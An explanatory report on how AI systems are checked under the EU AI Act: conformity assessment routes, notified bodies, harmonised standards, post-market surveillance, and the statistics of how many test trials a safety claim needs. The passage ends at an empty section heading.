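# Checking AI systems before sale, at registration and in use: what each stage can establish

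## The stages at which an AI system can be checked

An AI system can go through several safety checks in its life. Its developer can test it before selling it, an outside assessor can examine its design and the records behind it, and a public database can list it. The organisations that use it can monitor its performance. After an accident, somebody has to find the cause, and after a major change, somebody has to decide whether the earlier approval still holds. Medical devices and cars already go through similar sequences. Each check draws on different evidence, and a system that passes one may fail the next.

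The European Union's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, has rules for all of these stages. It entered into force on 1 August 2024. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), better known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended it.

The Act divides the work among four main actors, defined in *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the amended text. The *provider* develops an AI system, or has somebody develop it, and markets it or puts it into service under its own name. The *deployer*, such as a hospital or an employer, uses the system under its own authority. A *notified body* is an independent assessor that a member state has designated to carry out conformity assessments, which show whether a system meets the legal requirements for its type. A *market surveillance authority* is the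 public authority that checks products already on the market and can order their correction, withdrawal or recall.

### A scheme borrowed from product safety

This division of labour is older than AI regulation. Until the 1980s the European Community tried to write detailed technical specifications into law, one product at a time, and governments took years to agree on each. In 1985 they adopted the "new approach", under which laws would set only the essential safety requirements and European standards bodies would work out the technical detail. A manufacturer that showed its product met the requirements could put the CE marking on it and sell it in every member state. A 2008 reform added common rules for assessors and market surveillance.

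The AI Act applies the same scheme to software. If a provider follows a harmonised standard (a European technical standard cited in the EU's Official Journal), its system is presumed to meet the requirements the standard covers. Where AI is part of a product that already has its own safety law, the Act adds to that law. The European Parliament and Council list the AI-specific risks the Act is meant to address: bias, unpredictable behaviour, poor robustness or accuracy, vulnerability to attack, and a lack of transparency.

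The scheme fits some of these risks better than others. An engineer can measure a lift's load limit at the factory, but bias in a hiring tool depends partly on who applies and what recruiters do with the results. Such bias is also hard to see from outside. The European Commission's official overview, *AI Act*, says people often cannot find out why an AI system produced a result, so they struggle to tell whether it unfairly disadvantaged someone, for example in hiring.

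### Which systems count as high-risk

Most of the checks apply only to *high-risk* AI systems. According to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a system can be classified as high-risk in two ways.

The first, under Article 6(1), applies when the system is a safety component of a product covered by a law listed in Annex I, or is itself such a product, and the product must undergo a third-party conformity assessment. AI in robot-assisted surgery is a typical case. The 2026 amendment narrowed the definition of "safety component" to exclude software that serves only convenience, efficiency or similar non-safety purposes, unless its failure would endanger health and safety.

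The second route, under Article 6(2), depends on the system's *intended purpose*, which is the use the provider specifies for it. The system is normally high-risk if that use is listed in Annex III, which covers areas such as education, law enforcement and employment.

A tool that ranks job applicants takes the second route. One of the European Commission's worked examples for employment is software that compares CVs, skills and past placements with a job description or earlier hiring data, then returns scores or a list of the top five candidates. The Commission classes it as high-risk even though recruiters can override it, because the ranking is a primary input to the decision and could place candidates of one gender or candidates with disabilities lower.

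Some closely related software is not classed as high-risk. A program that only schedules interviews is exempt under Article 6(3) because it performs a narrow procedural task, though systems that profile people cannot use this exemption. A program that helps applicants tailor their own CVs is outside the employment category because the employer does not control it. Both examples come from draft guidance. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard points out that even the final version will not be binding, but expects national authorities to follow it.

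The checks a system faces therefore depend heavily on how its provider describes it. A vendor could call a ranking tool a filing aid and skip most of the later checks. The definition of intended purpose offers some protection because it covers sales material and promotional statements as well as the technical documentation (the file on a system's design, data, tests and risks), so an authority can compare the marketing with the documentation.

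### One hiring tool from design to withdrawal

Suppose a software company builds such a ranking tool to sell to employers.

During design, the company chooses the data, trains the model and decides what a good match is. Authorities have little say, since the Act does not cover research, testing and development before a system reaches the market, except for testing in real-world conditions. The company can also join a regulatory sandbox, a controlled setting in which an authority follows development under an agreed plan. The design stage still matters for every later check, because the finished tool must rest on training and testing data that meet the Act's quality criteria, and if the company keeps poor records during design, an assessor will have trouble reconstructing them afterwards.

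The company may not know everything about its own product either. If it builds on another firm's language model, it knows that model mainly through what the supplier discloses. Article 25(4) requires the two firms to agree in writing on the information and technical access the company needs to comply.

The conformity assessment comes before sale. For a hiring tool, the company carries it out alone, a procedure known as internal control. Among Annex III systems, notified bodies currently have a role only for biometric ones, such as face recognition. The company then enters the hiring tool in an EU database that records its identity, purpose and status. After that, it places the tool on the market, which means making it available in the EU for the first time. No one outside the company has to run the software before this point.

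Once an employer starts using the tool, it knows things the company does not, such as who applies, how recruiters work and how often anyone overrides a ranking. It usually cannot see the training data or the inside of the model, but it can keep the logs, assign competent people to oversee the tool and stop using it. The company has to run *post-market monitoring*, a planned collection and analysis of data on how the tool performs in use, and its customers hold much of that data.

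From here on, a market surveillance authority can step in. It can demand documents and data sets, inspect premises and, if other means are insufficient, ask for source code. It can order the company to correct the tool. It can also order a withdrawal, which stops further supply, or a recall, which takes the tool out of service at employers that already have it. If the company, or another firm in the same group, also developed the general-purpose model the tool is built on, the European Parliament and Council have given this job to the AI Office, part of the Commission. The Office can enter business premises, copy records and impose fines. Applicants have none of these powers, but they can complain to the market surveillance authority, through which a national equality body can also obtain the tool's documentation.

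Some failures count as *serious incidents*, which the provider must report. The definition covers deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, and serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. It also covers breaches of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights. A ranking tool could therefore cause a serious incident without injuring anybody, by unlawfully marking down older applicants. Such an incident is hard to notice because applicants see only their own result.

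The company may later retrain the tool in a way that affects compliance and that it did not plan for in the original assessment, or an employer may adapt the tool to choose whom to dismiss. Either change would be a *substantial modification* and would require a new conformity assessment. An employer that makes such a change takes over the provider's duties, and the original company must hand over documentation, disclose known failure modes and give access for testing.

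### Three kinds of requirement and four questions

The requirements that these checks apply are of three kinds, and the evidence for each is different.

Some requirements concern the product. Article 15 requires accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, which a tester with suitable data can at least partly measure before sale. Others concern the organisation. Article 9 requires a risk management system and Article 17 a quality management system. An assessor examines these by reading procedures and finding out whether staff follow them, but a company with exemplary procedures can still release an inaccurate tool.

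The remaining requirements concern use, chiefly human oversight (Article 14) and logging (Article 12). The provider must build in the means for these, such as a screen on which a recruiter can reject a ranking. Only the employer's records can show whether a recruiter with three hundred applications to read ever rejects one. The Act itself groups the requirements differently, placing risk management among the requirements on the system and quality management among the provider's duties.

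Four questions make the stages comparable. What object does the checker examine? What evidence is there? What can the checker order? And what does a wrong answer cost? For the hiring tool the answers are roughly these:

| Stage and checker | Object | Evidence | Power | Cost of a wrong answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before sale: the provider | The design and one version of the tool | Test results, technical documentation | To change the tool or hold it back | The same fault reaches every customer |
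| Registration: authorities and the public, reading the provider's entry | The entry in the database | The provider's statements | None from the entry alone; an authority can follow up | People miss the system or misjudge what it is for |
| Use: provider, deployer, authority | The tool in a particular workplace | Logs, overrides, complaints, hiring outcomes | Deployer: to stop using it. Authority: correction, withdrawal, recall | Harm builds up over many applications |
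| After an incident: provider, then authority | One failure and its cause | Logs, the version then in use, staff accounts | As in use | The fault recurs |
| Reassessment: the provider | The changed tool | The old file and new tests | To hold back the new version | An old approval covers a different tool |

A provider or authority can also wrongly judge a sound tool unsafe, which deprives employers, and perhaps applicants, of something useful. These mistakes leave much less evidence because nobody files an incident report about them.

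### When the rules apply

None of the high-risk requirements applies to the hiring tool yet. They take effect on 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and on 2 August 2028 for Annex I systems. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) lists the original dates as 2 August 2026 and 2 August 2027, respectively.

The European Parliament and Council justified the delay by saying that standards, guidance and the national authorities that would supervise the rules were all late. They argued that the added costs of keeping the original date would have outweighed the benefits. The European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI Act* (2025, last updated October 2026) reports that the European standards bodies missed two deadlines in 2025. Member states had until August 2025 to designate their authorities, but a year later the Future of Privacy Forum found that only a limited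 number had notified the Commission of a contact point.

According to *Digital Omnibus on AI* (Niestadt, 2026), the Commission first proposed that the rules start six or twelve months after it confirmed that standards or other compliance tools were available, and no later than the two present dates. It estimated that changing the timeline would save businesses between €68 million and €204 million. Lawmakers kept the two dates but dropped the condition, so the rules now start on those dates whether or not the standards are finished. Consumer and civil-society groups objected to any delay.

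The postponement covers only Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, the Act's chapter on high-risk systems. Section 1 classifies systems, Section 2 contains the requirements, and Section 3 contains the duties of providers, deployers and others in the supply chain. The only exception within these sections is Article 6(5), which obliges the Commission to issue guidelines on classification. Section 4, on notified bodies, has applied since August 2025. Section 5, which includes the articles on conformity assessment and registration, began to apply with most of the Act on 2 August 2026. Articles 72 and 73, which are in a different chapter and cover post-market monitoring and serious incidents, began to apply on the same date.

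Articles 72 and 73 bind providers of high-risk AI systems, but Article 6 determines which systems are high-risk, and its relevant parts do not apply yet. Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for "high-risk AI systems"*, an entry in a policy tracker, treats the two articles as applicable since 2 August 2026 to AI in most Annex I products, and counts this as an acceleration. That reading has a basis in the text, because the original Act delayed Article 6(1) "and the corresponding obligations" until August 2027, while the new wording postpones only the three sections.

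The tracker gives the correct formal date, but it is much less clear that anyone has a duty to perform from then, because there is no legal class of high-risk systems until Article 6 applies. Two details of the amending Regulation also suggest a later start. The Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance on monitoring plans, three months before the Annex III date. For machinery, which the amendment moved out of the Act's main regime, lawmakers want rules equivalent to Articles 72 and 73 to apply by 2 August 2028, expressly to align them with the high-risk rules.

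On that reading, a company whose hiring tool goes wrong in early 2027 probably has no duty under the AI Act to report it. Data protection and anti-discrimination law still apply, as do the Act's bans, including the ban on emotion recognition in workplaces. The gap may last longer for tools on sale before December 2027, because a separate exemption covers them until their design changes significantly.

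## Conformity assessment before a system is sold

Article 43 of the AI Act sets out three procedures for showing that a high-risk system meets the requirements in Section 2 of Chapter III. Those requirements cover risk management, data, documentation, logging, information for deployers, human oversight, and accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. A provider can rarely choose among the procedures, because which one applies depends on what the system is for, which product law covers it and whether harmonised standards exist.

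| System | Route | Who decides | What the provider ends up with |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Applicant-ranking tool | Internal control (Annex VI) | The provider | Its own declaration of conformity and a CE marking |
| Face-recognition system | Notified body (Annex VII), or internal control if the provider has fully applied harmonised standards | A notified body, or a public authority for police, immigration and asylum use | A quality-system approval, a certificate, a declaration, and a CE marking with the assessor's number |
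| AI medical device | Medical device law, with the AI Act's requirements added | A notified body for medical devices | Certificates under medical device law, one declaration for both laws, and a CE marking with the assessor's number |

All three routes start from the technical documentation. Annex IV, in Osborne Clarke's marked-up text, lists what it must contain. For the applicant-ranking tool, the company must state what the software optimises for, where its past hiring data came from and how the company cleaned the data. It must also state how accurate the rankings are for the specific groups of people employers will use the tool on, and what could foreseeably go wrong. The file must include test logs, and test reports dated and signed by the people responsible. Smaller companies may fill in a simplified form, which notified bodies must accept.

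### Internal control

Under Annex VI, which takes up less than a page, the company first verifies that its quality management system complies with Article 17. It then examines the technical documentation to assess whether the tool meets the Section 2 requirements. Finally, it verifies that the tool's design and development process and post-market monitoring are consistent with that documentation.

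Under Annex VI, the company judges whether the testing already in the file is enough evidence, and it does not have to run new tests. The people who built the tool can also make that judgement. A careful company will separate the two jobs, but a five-person start-up probably can't. The company can inspect its own data and model as closely as it likes, unless it bought the model from a supplier.

The company draws up an EU declaration of conformity instead of receiving a certificate. In it, the company must identify the tool, state that the tool complies with the Act, declare that it issues the document under its "sole responsibility", and give the name and function of the person who signed. It keeps the declaration for ten years and gives the authorities a copy if they ask. After drawing up the declaration, the company adds the CE marking, which for software can be a digital mark in the interface.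 A recruiter who sees only the letters "CE" on a login screen can infer that the vendor has declared conformity. If an outside assessor was involved, an identification number follows the letters.

Internal control applies to every system in points 2 to 8 of Annex III, which include credit scoring, exam marking and asylum decisions as well as hiring. Article 43(6) lets the Commission move any of these systems to the notified-body procedure by delegated act, without a new law, after considering how well internal control prevents harm and whether notified bodies have the capacity for the work.

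The Act also allows a system onto the market before its assessment is complete. Under Article 46, a market surveillance authority can authorise this for a limited period, for exceptional reasons such as public security or the protection of life. In an emergency, police can start using a system and request the authorisation afterwards. If the authority refuses, the police must stop using the system at once and discard the results.

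### Assessment by a notified body

The only biometric systems that can require assessment by a notified body are those in point 1 of Annex III, such as a camera system that picks out wanted people in a crowd. Software that only confirms that a traveller matches their passport photograph is outside this category.

The provider applies to a notified body of its choice and declares in writing that it has not lodged the same application with another. The notified body then examines whether the provider's quality management system (its procedures for design, testing, data handling and so on) satisfies Article 17, and examines the technical documentation of the particular AI system.

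The assessor's access to the system widens in steps:

1. It reads the documentation.
2. Where relevant, it gets full access to the training, validation and testing data, limited to what it needs for the task. The provider can supply this remotely.
3. It can require more evidence or further tests. If the provider's tests do not satisfy it, it must carry out adequate tests itself.
4. It can obtain the trained model, including its parameters, but only on a reasoned request, when it needs them to assess conformity and has exhausted all other reasonable means. Trade-secret law still applies.

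For face recognition, this order is mostly sensible. An assessor can run photographs of different groups of people through the system and count the errors without seeing the model's parameters. The order is less helpful when an assessor suspects a fault that ordinary test images would not trigger, because the assessor must show that all other methods have failed before examining the parameters. A notified body can also approve the system without running it if it finds the provider's own test reports convincing.

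If the notified body approves the system, it issues a "Union technical documentation assessment certificate". If it refuses, it must give detailed reasons. If it refuses because of the training data, the provider must retrain the system before applying again. Notified bodies must also tell one another which certificates and quality systems they have rejected. After approval, the body carries out periodic audits and may test the system again. The provider must give the body access to its premises for the audits.

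A certificate adds a second opinion, but the provider still signs the declaration of conformity under its sole responsibility and so remains legally responsible.

The market surveillance authority takes the notified body's place for police, immigration and asylum authorities, and the European Data Protection Supervisor takes it for the EU's own institutions. These arrangements keep sensitive systems away from private assessors, and the assessor has no commercial reason to please the provider. However, the authority that approved a system is also the one that would later have to find fault with it.

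### Assessment under existing product law

An AI medical device follows the procedure in the Medical Device Regulation, (EU) 2017/745, which sorts devices into classes by risk. Software that informs diagnosis or treatment normally falls in class IIa or above, where the manufacturer needs a notified body. Manufacturers of class I software usually don't need one, so their software is not high-risk under Article 6(1) of the AI Act.

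Suppose a company sells software that marks suspected tumours on scans. Its notified body audits the quality system and reviews technical documentation, including the clinical evidence. For most devices in classes IIa and IIb, the body reads the files of representative products only.

The AI Act adds its own requirements to this assessment instead of creating a second one. Under Article 43(3), the medical-device assessor checks whether the system meets the Section 2 requirements and has the same powers over data, tests and models as an assessor of face recognition. The European Parliament and Council amended the article in 2026 to make clear that the assessor must also assess the quality management system required by Article 17, which the company can build into the one it already runs for medical devices. The article does not apply the paragraphs of Annex VII that create the AI Act's own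 certificate, which suggests that the assessor will record its conclusions in the medical-device certificates.

Some systems qualify as high-risk by both routes. For example, software that triages emergency patients is on the Annex III list and may also be a medical device. Under the amendment, product law takes precedence, so software that is both goes to a medical-device assessor, even though the Annex III listing alone would have meant internal control.

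Other product laws let manufacturers avoid an outside assessor if they follow harmonised standards, an option toy makers have long had. Under the amended Article 43(3), toy makers keep this option for toys that contain high-risk AI only if they also apply harmonised standards or common specifications that cover all the Section 2 requirements.

A manufacturer planning a 2028 assessment under the product-law route does not yet know exactly which of the AI Act's requirements will apply. By 2 August 2027 the Commission has to specify where existing product law already gives equal or better protection, and it can limit the Act's requirements in those cases.

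### What a harmonised standard changes

The Section 2 requirements are broad. Article 15, for example, requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy, and reasonable people could disagree about what that means for a tumour detector, let alone for a program that ranks job applicants. A standard is supposed to turn such requirements into procedures, measurements and records that somebody can check.

Under Article 40, a system that follows a harmonised standard is presumed to conform, and an authority that disagrees bears the burden of proof. The presumption covers only the requirements that the standard covers, so following a cybersecurity standard creates no presumption that the system meets the requirements on bias.

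A published standard creates the presumption only once it is cited in the Official Journal. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission reviews whether a finished standard accurately reflects the Act before submitting it for citation. The first standard to complete this process was EN 18286, on quality management systems for AI providers. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced its publication on 30 July. Digital Policy Alert records that the Commission cited it on 14 October 2026, through Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274, so a provider that adopted the standard in August would have gained no legal benefit until October.

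EN 18286 was still the only harmonised standard for the Act when the European Parliamentary Research Service updated its timeline on 21 October 2026. A presentation published by the Council of the European Union names five foundational standards, which cover quality management (EN 18286), a trustworthiness framework, risk management, cybersecurity and conformity assessment. Luxembourg's official quality portal, Portail Qualité, lists the risk management standard and the first part of the trustworthiness framework as still under development. It also lists a second finished European standard from 2026, on the competence of professional AI ethicists, but this is not one of the five, and the Research Service does not count it as harmonised.

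EN 18286, a standard on quality management, is of limited help because it describes how a company should organise its work. It does not specify how accurate a face-recognition system should be or how to measure bias in a ranking. For high-risk systems, Article 40(1) also applies the presumption of conformity to the requirements in Section 2, while the duty to run a quality management system is in Section 3. Read literally, the article means that following EN 18286 creates little or no presumption of conformity. The Commission still cited the standard, and an assessor will probably treat compliance with it as good evidence of a sound quality system.

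The gap in standards matters most for face recognition. A provider of such a system can choose internal control only if it has applied harmonised standards, or common specifications in their place, to demonstrate compliance with Section 2. If these do not exist, or the provider has applied only part of them, it must follow Annex VII, which requires a notified body. If the Commission cites a standard with a restriction, the provider needs a notified body for the restricted part. As things stand, every such provider would need a notified body. Once the missing standards are available, some providers will be able to go without one, which could reduce the amount of outside assessment.

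The hiring company would use internal control even if the standards existed, but their absence makes the job harder and the result less certain. The company has to set its own thresholds for accuracy and bias and describe its solutions in detail in the technical documentation, without knowing whether an authority will later agree.

Without a standard, a notified body must also decide for itself whether the provider's solutions satisfy the wording of the Act, because it has no list of clauses to check them against. It relies on the provider's account of those solutions and any other technical specifications the provider used, and it may ask for more tests. Two competent bodies could reach different answers about the same system. To limit this, the Act requires notified bodies to meet in a coordination group and exchange information about assessments of similar systems.

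Under Article 41, the Commission can adopt *common specifications*, its own technical rules, if the standards bodies refuse a request, miss the deadline or deliver standards that are inadequate, including on fundamental rights. These rules create the same presumption of conformity as the standards would. The Commission can adopt them only if it has cited no suitable standard and does not expect to cite one within a reasonable time. The standards bodies have already missed two deadlines, but steady progress on the drafts would weaken the case for adopting common specifications.

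A few narrower presumptions do not depend on AI standards. Under Article 42, authorities presume that a system meets the requirement for data suited to its context if it was trained and tested on data from the setting where customers will use it. Certificates from recognised EU cybersecurity schemes also count towards meeting the cybersecurity requirements in Article 15.

A standard can settle what "appropriate" means in practice, so it matters who writes it. CEN and CENELEC are private associations, and their committees work largely out of public view. The European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, has asked the Commission for more openness about how the standards are developed (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

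### Who is allowed to assess

Before a conformity assessment body can offer AI assessments, a national *notifying authority* must check its independence, staff and procedures, designate it for particular types of system and notify the Commission, which keeps a public list. The authority can later restrict, suspend or withdraw the designation, and can make the body cancel certificates it should not have issued. If a member state fails to act against an incompetent body, the Commission can do so itself.

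Progress on designation has been slow, although the rules for it have applied since August 2025. Before the 2026 amendment became law, Team-NB, the association of notified bodies for medical devices, warned that designation could not begin until the EU and national governments had adopted implementing acts, perhaps in early 2027. If that forecast is right, no medical-device assessors would be designated under the AI Act by the end of 2026. The association also pointed out that this would leave less than two years to designate the assessors and then assess all the devices before August 2028.

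Team-NB's members want an easier path to designation, which gives it an interest in the matter, but the arithmetic is hard to dispute. Lawmakers have partly addressed the concern. A body can now apply once under both the AI Act and a product law, provided the product law has a procedure for it. Assessors already notified under product law can also check AI requirements before they have an AI Act designation, as long as an authority has assessed their independence and their staff's competence. They must apply for the AI Act designation by 28 January 2028.

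The amendment is unclear about what happens after that date. Its preamble describes the interim power as lasting 18 months from 27 July 2026, until late January 2028. The new Article 43(3) sets a deadline for applying but no end date for the power. If the preamble is right, an assessor whose application is still pending in February 2028 would have to stop, six months before the product rules start. The article's wording better supports letting the assessor continue, and articles normally take precedence over preambles.

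The new Annex XIV defines what each body may assess, using three families of codes:

| Codes | What they cover | Examples |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AIP 0102 to 0112 | The product law that applies | 0111, medical devices |
| AIB 0201 to 0203 | The type of biometric system | 0201, remote identification; 0203, emotion recognition |
| AIH 0101 to 0401 | The underlying technology | 0204, image and video; 0301, generative AI; 0401, emerging technologies, including agentic AI |

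Notifying authorities can combine a technology code with a product or biometric code. The crowd camera would naturally go to a body with AIB 0201 and AIH 0204, and the tumour detector to one with AIP 0111 and AIH 0204. A body that knows scanners well but has only assessed conventional software should not end up approving a generative model that writes radiology reports. No code exists for hiring tools, because no notified body assesses them. The codes are quite coarse. AIH 0301 covers every generative system, from a simple text generator to a system built on the most capable model available.

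The amendment also gives the Commission a new role. Under Article 75(1e), the AI Office is responsible for pre-market assessments of the systems it supervises, if they are high-risk and need third-party assessment. It supervises systems built on their provider's own general-purpose model and systems that are part of very large online platforms or search engines. The Commission delegates the assessments to notified bodies, which act on its behalf. The provider pays the notified body directly, and the Commission can withdraw the delegation immediately if the body does the job badly.

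This new power over the biggest AI developers is narrow because few systems meet all the conditions. The rule for systems built on a company's own model excludes regulated products such as medical devices, and most Annex III uses do not need third-party assessment. That mainly leaves biometric systems, such as a tool that sorts a social network's users by age or ethnicity from their photographs. If a leading developer builds a hiring tool on its own model, the developer alone will assess the tool before sale, and the AI Office will supervise it once it is on sale.

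### Is outside assessment stronger?

An independent assessor has less reason than the company to overlook problems, may have seen the same fault in other products and can refuse a certificate. But the history of medical devices gives some reason to doubt that independent assessment is better than a company checking its own work.

The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) made silicone breast implants. TÜV Rheinland, a German notified body, approved PIP's quality system under the medical device directive then in force. It visited the factory eight times between 1998 and 2008 and announced every visit in advance. In that period it never inspected PIP's business records or had the implants examined. For years PIP filled most of its implants with a cheaper, unapproved industrial silicone, and its founder later admitted ordering staff to hide this from the auditors. French inspectors discovered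 the substitution in March 2010, after surgeons had reported unusual numbers of ruptures. By then hundreds of thousands of women around the world had received PIP implants.

Elisabeth Schmitt, a German patient, sued TÜV Rheinland. She argued that checking PIP's invoices and delivery notes would have exposed the fraud. In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice held that the directive gave notified bodies no general duty to make unannounced visits, examine devices or read business records. Such a duty arose only once a body had evidence that a device might not comply. In 2021, however, the Court of Appeal in Paris found on the facts that TÜV Rheinland had been negligent.

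The case does not show that self-assessment would have worked better, since PIP was willing to deceive an auditor and was unlikely to have been more honest without one. But the certificate gave surgeons and patients confidence that TÜV Rheinland's checks could not support, because those checks covered procedures and documents, while the fraud was in the product.

An AI provider could similarly submit one version of a system and sell another. It could also leave the worst results out of its test reports. An assessor who reads only the file would probably miss both. Independent testing has a good chance of exposing the selective reporting, and comparing the tested version with the one on sale could expose the substitution. Annex VII permits these checks but requires few of them. It mentions only "periodic audits", whereas the EU's current medical device law requires unannounced audits at least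 once every five years. The face-recognition company may therefore never have an unannounced audit, although the tumour detector's maker can expect one.

Defenders of internal control reply that market surveillance authorities can still demand the documentation and order a recall after the assessment. Under Article 99, a provider that breaks its obligations also risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover (for smaller companies, whichever is lower). They add that the provider knows its own system better than any outside assessor, and that assessors are already scarce, so sending them every hiring tool and exam-marking program could produce long queues or hurried reviews.

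The point about capacity is serious, but the point about penalties is weaker than it looks, because surveillance and fines apply equally to a provider that holds a certificate. They are therefore no reason to require an outside check before sale for one system and not another. The PIP case also shows how much depends on detection. Surveillance caught the company only after surgeons had ruptures to report. A hiring tool that marks down older applicants produces nothing so visible, and a company that doubts anyone will notice has less reason to fear a large fine.

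Outside assessment is probably better at catching honest mistakes, such as a company not thinking to check its system's accuracy on darker-skinned faces, than deliberate deception. Its value against deception depends on whether the assessor examines the system that customers will receive. An assessment that covers only the paperwork can do harm if buyers see the number beside the CE marking and do fewer checks of their own.

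The Annex VII certificate, as its title suggests, certifies an assessment of technical documentation. It names the provider, identifies the system and gives the assessor's conclusions and any conditions. A police force that buys a certified face-recognition system knows that, on the date of the certificate, an assessor judged the documented design to meet the Act's requirements and had approved the process behind it. The force cannot tell from the certificate alone whether the assessor ran the software, or how the software will perform on footage from the force's own cameras.

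## What tests before release can prove

Assessments of AI systems before sale rely heavily on test results. Testers take their cases from the past or invent them, but the hospital or police force that buys the system will use it on future cases. A pre-release test therefore depends on a guess about what those cases will be like. If the guess is right, a statistician can calculate exactly what the results support, but the calculation cannot show whether the guess is right.

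Suppose the maker of software that marks suspected tumours on scans wants to claim that the software misses fewer than 1% of tumours. Each trial uses a scan that contains a confirmed tumour, and the software fails if it leaves the tumour unmarked.

### How many trials a claim needs

Software with a true failure rate of p passes one trial with probability 1 − p, and passes all of n independent trials with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is 1%, it passes all of 100 trials about 37% of the time, so a clean record on 100 trials is weak evidence that the failure rate is below 1%.

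For 95% confidence, the maker needs a test so long that software with a failure rate of 1% or more would get through it at most 5% of the time:

0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 ≈ 298.1

It takes 299 trials without a failure to show, with 95% confidence, that a system's failure rate is below 1%. After n trials without a failure, the upper bound on the rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n. Thirty such trials show only that the rate is below about 10%, and 3,000 show that it is below about 0.1%.

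The bound also has a general form for tests in which some trials fail, which deVadoss (2026), in *Conformance as a Distribution*, a theoretical paper on certifying AI systems, takes as its starting point. After k failures in n trials, the upper bound U is the failure rate at which the chance of seeing k or fewer failures is exactly α, the error the tester will accept (5% in this example). As a formula:

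U(k, n) = Beta⁻¹(1 − α; k + 1, n − k)

Here Beta⁻¹ is the quantile function of the beta distribution, which most statistics software includes. One miss in 299 trials raises the bound to about 1.6%, and the claim fails. A maker needs 473 trials to allow for one miss and 628 to allow for two. It has to fix the number of trials beforehand, because the 5% error rate no longer holds if it extends the test whenever a miss occurs.

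The 95% describes the test procedure, not the chance that a product that passes is good enough. If most of the products that makers submit are bad, a fair share of those that pass may be bad too. A maker that could repeat the test as often as it liked would also eventually pass with a bad product.

A short test also rejects many good products. Software that misses 0.5% of tumours, half the limit, fails a test of 299 trials 78% of the time. Even software that misses 0.1% fails about one time in four. A longer test that permits a few misses rejects fewer good products, but confirmed tumour scans are expensive to collect.

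All of this assumes that the trials are independent. If the 299 scans come from thirty patients, the maker has something closer to thirty trials, because software that misses a tumour on one scan will often miss it on the next scan of the same patient. *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues, 2026) discusses the same difficulty with software that looks for melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, in photographs of moles. Keeping all of a patient's photographs in either the training data or the test data gives developers a better idea of how the software will do on new patients, but makes it harder to balance the test set in other respects.

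Article 9(8) of the AI Act requires the provider to define metrics and probabilistic thresholds in advance and to test the system against them before it reaches the market. As deVadoss points out, the Act does not set a confidence level, so a claim of "99% accuracy" could rest on a hundred trials or a hundred thousand.

### Small groups of users

Suppose that 1% of patients have a metal implant that distorts their scans, and the maker wants to give them the same assurance as everyone else. It needs 299 trials without a failure on scans from these patients. If it picks patients at random, it needs about 29,900 trials to include 299 with the implant on average, and roughly half of such tests would still fall short.

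Proposition 4 in deVadoss's paper states that, for a group that makes up a share m of users, the total number of trials needed is at least the number needed from that group divided by m. In the paper's example of a misleading overall test, a system fails in 15% of cases for 1% of users and in 2% of cases for the rest, and the limit is 5%. The overall failure rate is then 2.13%, so a test on 400 random cases approves the system 85% of the time, and a test on 1,600 cases approves it almost every time. The larger test measures the average more accurately, but the average is below the limit even though the small group's failure rate is three times the limit. With these failure rates, the group could make up as much as 23% of users before the overall rate reached the limit.

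deVadoss calculates that a tester would need 312 cases from the small group to certify it on its own, or 31,200 cases in all. This total differs slightly from 29,900 because deVadoss uses a 5% limit and a stricter confidence level of 97.5%, and requires that a good system pass at least 80% of the time.

These totals apply to random sampling. A maker that can find patients with the implant directly, for example through hospital records, needs only about 299 of their scans. Someone testing an applicant-ranking tool can also seek out CVs from older applicants. Testers need the full totals for groups they cannot identify beforehand, either because the records do not contain the characteristic or because nobody has realised that it matters.

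Testing several groups requires more trials per group. If the maker tests ten groups separately at 95% confidence and all ten have failure rates exactly at the limit, the chance that at least one wrongly passes is about 40%. To reduce that chance to 5%, the maker can allow each group a 0.5% chance of wrongly passing, which requires 528 trials per group with no failures. Combinations of characteristics multiply the number of groups. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues warn that a test set can have the right proportions of women and of Black patients but still contain too few Black women to reveal a fault that affects them.

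### Harms too rare to test for

A tumour detector misses tumours often enough that testers can count the misses, but deaths in car crashes are so rare for the distance people drive that the same calculation gives absurd answers.

In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the research institute RAND, Kalra and Paddock calculated how far driverless cars would have to drive to prove they were safe. The United States had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles of driving in 2013. If each mile is a trial, the formula above gives ln 0.05 / ln(1 − 0.0000000109), or about 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars, driving day and night at 25 miles per hour, would take about 12.5 years to drive that far. Google's fleet, the best known at the time, had driven about 1.3 million miles autonomously between 2009 and 2015.

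Kalra and Paddock also asked two harder questions, which allow for some failures:

| What the miles should show, at 95% confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The rate is no higher than the human one, with no failures during the test | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| The true rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
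| The rate is 20% lower than the human one, with an 80% chance of detecting this | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

Even a car safer than human drivers would probably not complete the minimum 275 million miles without a death. If it killed 20% fewer people per mile, it would cause 2.4 deaths on average over that distance and have only about a 9% chance of causing none. The human death rate used as the benchmark has also changed over time, falling from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013.

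The figures in the columns for injuries and crashes look more manageable, and a company could reasonably test for those first. It would then have to assume that a car with few minor crashes also has few fatal ones, although the two may have different causes. Kalra and Paddock recommend adding simulations, scenario tests and pilot studies, and they expect some uncertainty to remain when the cars go on sale. Waymo's cars do crash less often than human drivers, according to the US Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (*Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people*), but that evidence comes from cars already in service.

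### When real cases differ from test cases

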